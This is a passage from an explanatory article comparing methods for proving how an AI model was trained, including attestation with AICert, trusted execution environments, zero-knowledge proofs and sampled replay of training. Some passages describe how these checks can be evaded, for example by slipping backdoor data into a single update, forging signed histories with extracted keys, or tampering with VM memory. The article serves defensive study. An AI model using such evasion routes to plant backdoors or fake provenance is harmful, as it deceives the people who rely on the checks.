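| Cloud provider | Azure | Amazon's and Google's clouds |
| GPUs | A machine with one A100 by default | Several GPUs, and Azure's confidential GPUs |
| Data | Publicly available online data | No stated plan for private data |
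| Test results | Not part of the certificate | A link between the weights and their benchmark scores |

Requiring public data makes a certificate easier to check, because the verifier can download the same files, but it rules out most companies that fine-tune models on their own documents. Training on a single GPU limits the size of the model, and frontier developers use many thousands at once.

Despite the version number 1.0, Mithril tells people not to use AICert in production. As of August 2025, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a security guidance page from the American research organisation RAND, lists the tool under "commercial off-the-shelf solutions" but repeats the warning. The wording is almost the same as Mithril's, so RAND probably based the warning on Mithril's notice and not on a separate test.

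By then H Company, a Paris startup that builds AI agents to operate ordinary software, had acquired Mithril. The acquisition took place in May 2025, according to the company database Dealroom. H Company has since concentrated on those agents and released its Holo4 models for them in September 2026. There is no sign of a newer version of AICert. Mithril named no outside users in its announcements or documentation, and no developer is known to have released a model with an AICert certificate.

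## Other ways to prove a model's origin

AICert is one of several tools for showing how a developer made a model. The others differ mainly in whom the verifier has to trust, and those that require the least trust are by far the slowest.

### Signatures and bills of materials

The simplest option is for the publisher to sign the finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, develops free software for this in a project called Model Signing or Model Transparency. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that the project focuses on showing that a model is authentic and unaltered, and that tracking how it was made requires additional tools.

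In 2024, AICert's developers argued that their tool was necessary because Model Transparency did not support GPUs. This argument is only partly convincing, because signing a model means hashing a file, which an ordinary processor can do. GPU support matters only for recording the training, because the recording software has to run where the training runs. By 2025, according to Spoczynski and colleagues, some developers had begun to use SLSA, a framework for recording how software is built, when fine-tuning models. But the reader of such a record still has to trust whoever runs the build service. A stronger argument for AICert is its TPM quote, which lets the verifier check what software made the record.

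A careful developer would provide both a signature and an AICert certificate. The signature shows who published the model but not how they trained it. The certificate shows what ran on a machine, but anyone with an Azure account can get one, and nothing in its quote identifies a trustworthy publisher.

Two projects add signatures to bills of materials. TAIBOM, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, attaches signed statements to the components of an AI system. With AIBoMGen, the platform that runs the training generates the signed bill of materials, so a developer cannot simply make up its contents. The verifier has to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer, much as AICert's verifier has to trust Microsoft.

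### Trusted execution environments

A TPM records which software a machine starts but does not protect that software afterwards. Someone who controls the hypervisor, the program that runs a cloud provider's virtual machines, could change a training job's memory without changing any PCR. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The processor isolates part of its memory from everything else on the machine, including the hypervisor, and signs a measurement of the code inside with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, while AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine.

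With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the verifier can trust a chip company instead of everyone with high-level access to the cloud. The builder can also keep the training data secret from the cloud provider. But TEEs also have flaws. For example, researchers have found ways to extract signing keys from AMD's security processor.

Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn (2023), in *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves*, used TEEs to link models to their training two months before Mithril announced AICert. Early versions of SEV let only a virtual machine's owner check its measurement, so they made the owner a small program in an SGX enclave on a second computer. The enclave starts the virtual machine, checks its measurement and gives it a secret key, which the virtual machine later uses to authenticate its results to the enclave. The enclave then obtains a quote that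 anyone can check.

To test the design, the researchers trained models with 12 scripts for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Each virtual machine ran one script, hashed the resulting model together with the script's printed output, and requested a quote. This let a verifier confirm that a particular script and dataset had produced the model. The enclave's work took about a third of a second per run, or less than 0.5 percent of the virtual machine's running time, not counting any slowdown from SEV itself.

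They also used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that an attacker could not forge a report without compromising the particular machines involved or their manufacturers' keys. The proof assumes that the hardware works as intended, but this version of SEV had no integrity protection. Other researchers had shown that an attacker could rearrange a virtual machine's memory to run arbitrary code without changing its measurement.

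Mithril's claim to have been first therefore holds only in a narrow sense. Antonino and colleagues had already published working code that tied a model to its script and data, but it ran on ordinary processors and needed two machines with different security hardware. Mithril may have been the first to release an open-source tool that did the same for language models on a rented GPU. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues also overlooked earlier work. In *Laminator* (2024), more than a year after the SEV paper, they wrote that they knew of no previous use of TEEs to make machine learning verifiable.

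Laminator covers more of a model's life cycle than AICert does. It runs Python scripts inside SGX enclaves to produce signed statements, called property cards, about a dataset, a training run, a test result or a single answer. A verifier can combine these cards. For example, one card might show that a model was trained on a certain dataset, another that the dataset had a certain ratio of men to women, and a third that the same model reached a certain accuracy on a standard test.

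Duddu and colleagues measured how much running time each kind of card adds. For training, hashing and signing added at most 0.32 percent, and 0.01 percent or less for the four larger models. The increase was at most 0.35 percent for accuracy tests and about 2 percent for statistics about a dataset. These percentages compare Laminator with the same job already running inside SGX, so they exclude any time added by moving the job into an enclave.

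Certifying single answers added much more overhead, because the quote took about 29 milliseconds and the smallest model answered in less than one. The overhead ranged from 40 percent to almost 4,000 percent. The researchers suggested getting one quote for a signing key and then using that key to sign each answer. They list the resulting overhead as 0.17 to 1.17 percent, but this seems to be a mistake, because the times they report, such as 0.88 milliseconds of extra work on a 0.75-millisecond answer, give 17 to 117 percent.

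Laminator's tests used small models. The largest had 14.7 million weights, about 1/75 as many as TinyLlama, and training it on a processor took almost 11 hours.

Intel Labs' Atlas tries to cover the whole pipeline, from preparing data to deploying the model. It runs each stage inside a TDX virtual machine, hashes the stage's inputs and outputs, and signs a record of what happened. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model and the data behind it. This would fill the biggest gap in an AICert certificate, but only if the base model's developer also used Atlas.

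Atlas puts these records in a transparency log, a public list that the operator can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole list. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy could notice. The log also makes it harder for a developer to withdraw an embarrassing record. But Atlas still relies on the log's operator to record the correct reference values, and a developer can keep a run out of the log by training the model elsewhere.

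Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, which is an older language model, and a model that ranks search results. They report that Atlas lengthened training by less than 8 percent, mostly because of the time needed to write the records. They call these tests preliminary and give no running times, so the figure is weaker evidence than Laminator's.

Confidential GPUs would make such systems much more useful. Without one, a builder has to train slowly on a protected processor or use a GPU that the TEE does not cover. AICert also uses an unprotected GPU. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that lets a TEE on the main processor use the GPU securely, and Duddu and colleagues cite tests in which performance was comparable to ordinary use. The GPU can also attest its own firmware, so a verifier could detect altered firmware that AICert would miss. Neither Laminator nor Atlas had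 been extended to these GPUs when their developers described them.

Confidential GPUs also add Nvidia to the list of companies the verifier has to trust, and Nvidia keeps its designs secret.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The verifier does not have to repeat the computation or trust the machine that ran it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for neural networks. The AI builder first publishes a commitment to the weights and data, a short fingerprint that prevents anyone from changing them later. Unlike an ordinary hash, it also lets the builder prove facts about the contents without revealing the rest.

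Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a long sum. A method called the sumcheck protocol can verify such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the builder has committed to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 5 and claims that they add up to 11. These are the values of

f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1. The protocol then goes as follows:

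1. The builder sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 3 + 5x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4, and computes g(4) = 23.
3. The builder sends h(y) = f(4, y), which is 9 + 5y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 23.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, and computes h(7) = 44. The builder uses the commitment to prove that f(4, 7) is also 44.

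If the builder had claimed that the sum was 12, the correct g would have failed the first check. A false g, such as 3 + 6x, would pass, but it gives 27 at x = 4. The builder would then need a false h, such as 9 + 9y, which gives 72 at y = 7 instead of 44. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line goes undetected only if the verifier picks the point where it crosses the correct one. Real systems choose from around 2²⁵⁴ possible values, which makes picking that point by chance practically impossible. They also hide the messages, which would otherwise reveal information about the private numbers.

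The protocol needs one more round each time the list doubles, so a billion numbers take only 30 rounds. This makes checking fast, but the builder still has to process all the numbers in a form that suits the proof.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how long it takes to prove steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains small extra matrices. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

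According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step this way takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving one pass through the 2,000 examples in Mithril's TinyLlama demonstration, one example at a time, would take almost three days for the 3-billion-weight model. It would take more than six days if the builder had to make new commitments at every step.

A faster system may already exist. Xia and colleagues list a time of 17 to 31 seconds per step, on two to four GPUs, for one method, but its developers do not give the size of the model. The method can also combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes what a proof of fine-tuning can rule out: using an example that the agreed data policy forbids, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the training settings.

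Unlike AICert, these proofs can keep the training data private, but then the verifier cannot search it for poisoned examples. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure is built into the proof or the program that checks the proof. The procedure therefore usually stays visible, though some developers consider it a trade secret.

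The proof also covers slightly different arithmetic from what a GPU normally uses. Existing systems convert the model's numbers to whole numbers on a fixed scale, because ordinary GPU rounding does not fit the mathematics of the proof. A developer who trained a model in the usual way could not use such a proof to certify its exact weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving less. The developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves how well the model scored. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, regardless of how long training had lasted. Such a proof could help a regulator check a claim about safety, but it does not show where the model came from.

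In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to verify the training of much larger models. The developer would record hashes during training, and a separate device would record the traffic between machines. An auditor would then demand proofs for a random sample of the work. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. Nobody has built the system, and they list 13 open problems, so these figures are best read as targets.

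### Replaying part of the training

Several methods that use neither special hardware nor zero-knowledge proofs also rely on checking a sample. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed that developers save copies of a model during training so that a verifier could rerun some of the training between one copy and the next. Other researchers later found ways to fake such records.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took a statistical approach in 2023. A language model briefly does unusually well on text it has just seen, so saved copies of the model contain traces of which data it trained on and in what order. If a developer lists data that the model never saw, the traces of that data should be missing. But a developer can train on everything listed and then add something else. Liu and Sharma tested the method in *Training Witnesses* (2026) and found that it could not reliably detect such additions, which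 an attacker would use to plant a backdoor.

Their own system, released in September 2026, records every update to the weights. For each one, it fingerprints the weights before and after, hashes the training data and adds a signed entry to a chain. To make the fingerprint quickly, it combines the numbers in each weight matrix into a much smaller set and hashes that. It then replays about 1 percent of the updates on the training machine and checks that the results match. The choice of updates depends on a hash of the entry, so the trainer cannot know which ones the system will replay until the entry is complete. A verifier can check the finished chain without a powerful computer, and can ask whether a particular piece of text was in the training data.

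Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, trained from scratch. With the largest model split across two GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system performs best in this setup because it can do some of its work while the GPUs exchange data. It adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof and, unlike AICert, covers training from scratch.

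The system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model. But the researchers spread that data evenly over the training run, which makes it easier to catch. If a trainer cheats in 250 separate updates, the chance that a 1 percent sample misses them all is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If the trainer cheats in only one, the chance is 99 percent. PoisonGPT needed just one change to one matrix, so a trainer who made such an edit in a single update might well go undetected.

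The system also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to hide its keys, and they assume that the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate it. This is a weak point because a trainer who extracted the keys could sign a false history. Running the program inside a TEE, or at least on a machine with a measured boot like AICert's, would make that harder, but the verifier would then have to trust the hardware again.

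### The methods side by side

The costs below come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it shows | Whom the verifier trusts | Extra cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or signed bill of materials | Who vouches for the model or its ingredients | The signer | Hashing and signing | Works at any size |
| AICert | Which inputs and software produced the fine-tuned weights | Microsoft and AICert's code | No published timings | Example with 1.1 billion weights |
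| SEV with SGX (Antonino and colleagues) | Which script and data produced the model | AMD, Intel and the measured code | Under 0.5% of running time, excluding SEV itself | 12 TensorFlow scripts |
| Laminator | Training, data statistics, test scores and answers | Intel and the measured code | Up to 0.32% for training already in SGX | 14.7 million weights |
| Atlas | Each recorded stage of the pipeline | Intel, the log's operator and the measured code | Under 8% in preliminary tests | BERT and a search-ranking model |
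| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | That each fine-tuning step was correct | The cryptography and the proof software | About 1,000 times the step itself | Single steps, 13 billion weights |
| Training Witnesses | That a random sample of updates was correct | The disguised signing program | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2 billion weights |
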